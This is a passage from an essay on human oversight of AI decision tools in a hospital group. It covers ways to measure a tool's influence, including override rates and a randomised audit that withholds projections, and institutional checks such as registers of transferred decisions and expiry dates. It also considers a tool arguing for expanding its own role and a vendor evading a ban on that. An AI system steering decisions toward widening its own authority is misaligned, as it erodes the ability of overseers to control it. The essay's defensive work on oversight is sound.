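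Other researchers think oversight is worth repairing. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that it works if overseers have enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over themselves, and intentions that fit the role. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, its care coordinators lacked enough power, because managers disciplined them for departing from the projection. A hospital board usually has the power but lacks the facts. Training staff about automation bias would fix neither problem.

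Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes to treat them as democracies treat officials. His principles include fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This is a practical reply to Green, because an institution can adopt such checks without first proving that its overseers are reliable. The checks cost more than employing a single overseer, and a committee can also approve decisions without examining them.

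Demanding evidence can also protect a bad status quo. The ward managers never had to prove that they allocate beds well. If the tool has to pass a trial and the managers don't, patients may wait longer while the trial runs. Judging both by the same trial would be fairer.

### Measures, and how each can mislead

Whoever does the overseeing needs something to measure. Three candidates are fairly easy to define.

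| Measure | Definition | Why it can look too low | Why it can look too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that people reject | The advice is good, or the system proposes only what people will accept | People reject trivial suggestions and accept the important ones |
| Share first proposed by the system | Share of agenda items and metrics that the system suggested before anyone else did | Staff present the system's ideas as their own | Staff asked the system to draft items they already wanted |
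| Decisions changed | Share of decisions that would have been different without the projection | Changes in opposite directions cancel out | Chance, if there are few decisions |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because software can log it automatically, but it is also the least informative. If people reject 2 percent of recommendations, the tool may be excellent, or people may be accepting its recommendations without reading them. The rate is also easy to fake, since a manager who hears that auditors worry about rates below 5 percent can reject a few harmless suggestions a week. A sudden fall in the rate, with no improvement in the tool, is a more useful warning than a low rate.

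Counting who first proposed each item measures control over the options, which counting overrides can't do. But the count treats all items alike. Suppose the tool was first to propose 10 of the 40 items on a board's agenda, or 25 percent. If one of those 10 was the metric by which the board judged the other 39, the tool influenced all of them. Metrics and baselines therefore each need a separate count. Dahl's warning also applies, since whoever proposes an item first may only be guessing what the boss wants.

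*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a single score for the gap between an organisation's documented authority and the authority people exercise in practice. The score would draw on decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to endorse a score before anyone used it. A separate audit would examine who controls an AI agent's objectives and permissions. The audit is well aimed, because in most of the field cases the people who controlled these gained the most. But Shariff has not yet tested the method, and combining the evidence into one score would raise the question of who sets the weights.

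### A withholding audit

The best way to find out whether projections change decisions is to withhold some of them at random. The Wisconsin trial did this with bail recommendations, and an institution could do it routinely.

Suppose the hospital group's managers consider 1,000 spending proposals a year, each with an AI projection of what it would do to waiting times. An auditor picks 200 at random, and the managers decide those without seeing the projection. They approve 96 of the 200, or 48 percent. They approve 568 of the other 800, or 71 percent. The projections raised approval by 23 points. To see how much of that could be chance, the auditor calculates

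standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 800) = 0.039.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 23 points, from about 15 to 31. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole shift.

The 23 points is a net effect: the share of proposals that the projections turned from refusal to approval, minus the share they turned from approval to refusal. If they turned 23 percent to approval and none to refusal, they changed 23 percent of decisions. If they turned 52 percent to approval and 29 percent to refusal, they changed 81 percent, the most these approval rates allow. Had managers approved 60 percent both with and without projections, the audit would have shown no net effect, even though the projections could have changed as many as 80 percent of decisions.

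An auditor can uncover some of the hidden changes by having the tool make all 1,000 projections and sealing the 200. The results might look like this.

| What the projection favours | Share of proposals | Approved without seeing it | Approved after seeing it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 70% | 45% | 86% | +41 points |
| Refusal | 30% | 55% | 36% | −19 points |
| All proposals | 100% | 48% | 71% | +23 points |

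The projections then changed at least 0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 19 = 34 percent of decisions, about one and a half times the net figure. This is also a minimum, because changes could still cancel out within each row.

None of this shows that the changes were bad. If the projections are accurate, a shift of 23 points may mean that managers now approve good proposals they used to turn down. The auditor also has to compare outcomes, but those of refused proposals would be missing, as in any selective labels problem.

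Hardt and colleagues point out that the measured effect of any one action a firm could take is a lower bound on its performative power. Withholding projections is one such action, so whoever can switch them off has at least as much power as the audit measures, within sampling error. They may have much more, because slanting a projection could move approvals further than withholding one would.

The audit cannot detect effects that apply to all 1,000 proposals. If using the tool has led managers to judge everything by waiting times, they will also judge the 200 proposals whose projections they don't see that way. Staff may also write every proposal to get a favorable projection, and managers who have read 800 projections will have a good idea of what the other 200 projections contain.

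The main obstacle for a board is that it makes too few decisions. If a board made 60 decisions a year and withheld the projection from 12 of them, it would find the same 23 points with an interval from about −8 to 54, which is too wide to be useful. Decisions about who decides are rarer still. If three of the group's 1,000 proposals would widen the tool's remit, there is about an even chance that none of the three are among the 200.

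A board could instead write down a provisional decision before opening each projection. The record would show every change of mind in either direction, including on the rare decisions that matter most. Directors might put less thought into a first answer they know they can revise, or cling to it out of pride, so the count would be less reliable than a randomised one. But the method takes almost no effort, and it makes directors form their own view.

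### Rules an institution could adopt

Measurement only helps if somebody acts on it, and some rules would help even without it.

A *register of transferred decision rights* would list each decision that has moved to a system, who made it before, when it moved, who can take it back, and who still knows how to make it. The entry for the beds might show that managers at two of the ten hospitals still allocate them by hand. If the register lists nobody who still knows how to make a decision, the group can no longer reverse that transfer in practice. The register should also include default settings and requirements to justify departing from a system's output, because these move authority without a vote. It can't record what nobody notices, such as a plan that the tool never lists.

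Registers also need enforcement. In 2024, Britain required its central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records by January 2025. A register that covered only transferred decisions would be shorter and easier to check.

*Recording projections in advance* means that the vendor files the projected number, baseline, horizon and method before the board votes, and someone later scores the projection against the result. This stops the vendor from choosing a more favorable baseline afterwards. Even a short record can expose overconfidence. If a tool's 90 percent ranges are well calibrated and its errors are independent, four or more of ten results will fall outside the ranges only about one time in 80, so a board that sees four misses in ten has good reason to distrust them. But nobody can score the projection for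 the option the board rejected, and a self-confirming projection will score well.

An *independent second projection* helps most with mistakes about cause and effect. The second analyst should work for someone else, use a different model and choose a baseline before seeing the first report. Commissioning one for every decision would waste money, but transfers of decision rights are rare enough to justify one each time.

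*Expiry dates* return a decision to the people who used to make it unless the board votes to renew the transfer. Those who want to continue the transfer then have to argue for it, which helps because the case for stopping is usually harder to make. But renewal can become a formality. The US Congress put expiry dates on some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then repeatedly extended those powers until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates are even less useful if nobody is ready to take over, so a hospital group would need to keep some wards under its managers throughout. The board would also need those wards for comparison when it votes.

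Finally, an institution could *ban a system from making the only argument for expanding its own role*. The tool could still report that it would shorten waits in three more hospitals, but the board couldn't approve the expansion until someone with no stake in the result had also argued for it. The rule doesn't restrict ordinary advice, so it avoids the objection that tracking influence would flag everything useful. It also applies before the system gains authority, when refusing is easiest.

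A vendor could evade the ban by running a second product under another name, or by paying a consultant to restate the tool's figures. The rule must therefore cover everything from the same vendor or built on the same model, and the second case must use its own data. The rule should also cover the ward managers, since they have as much interest in keeping the beds as the vendor has in taking them.
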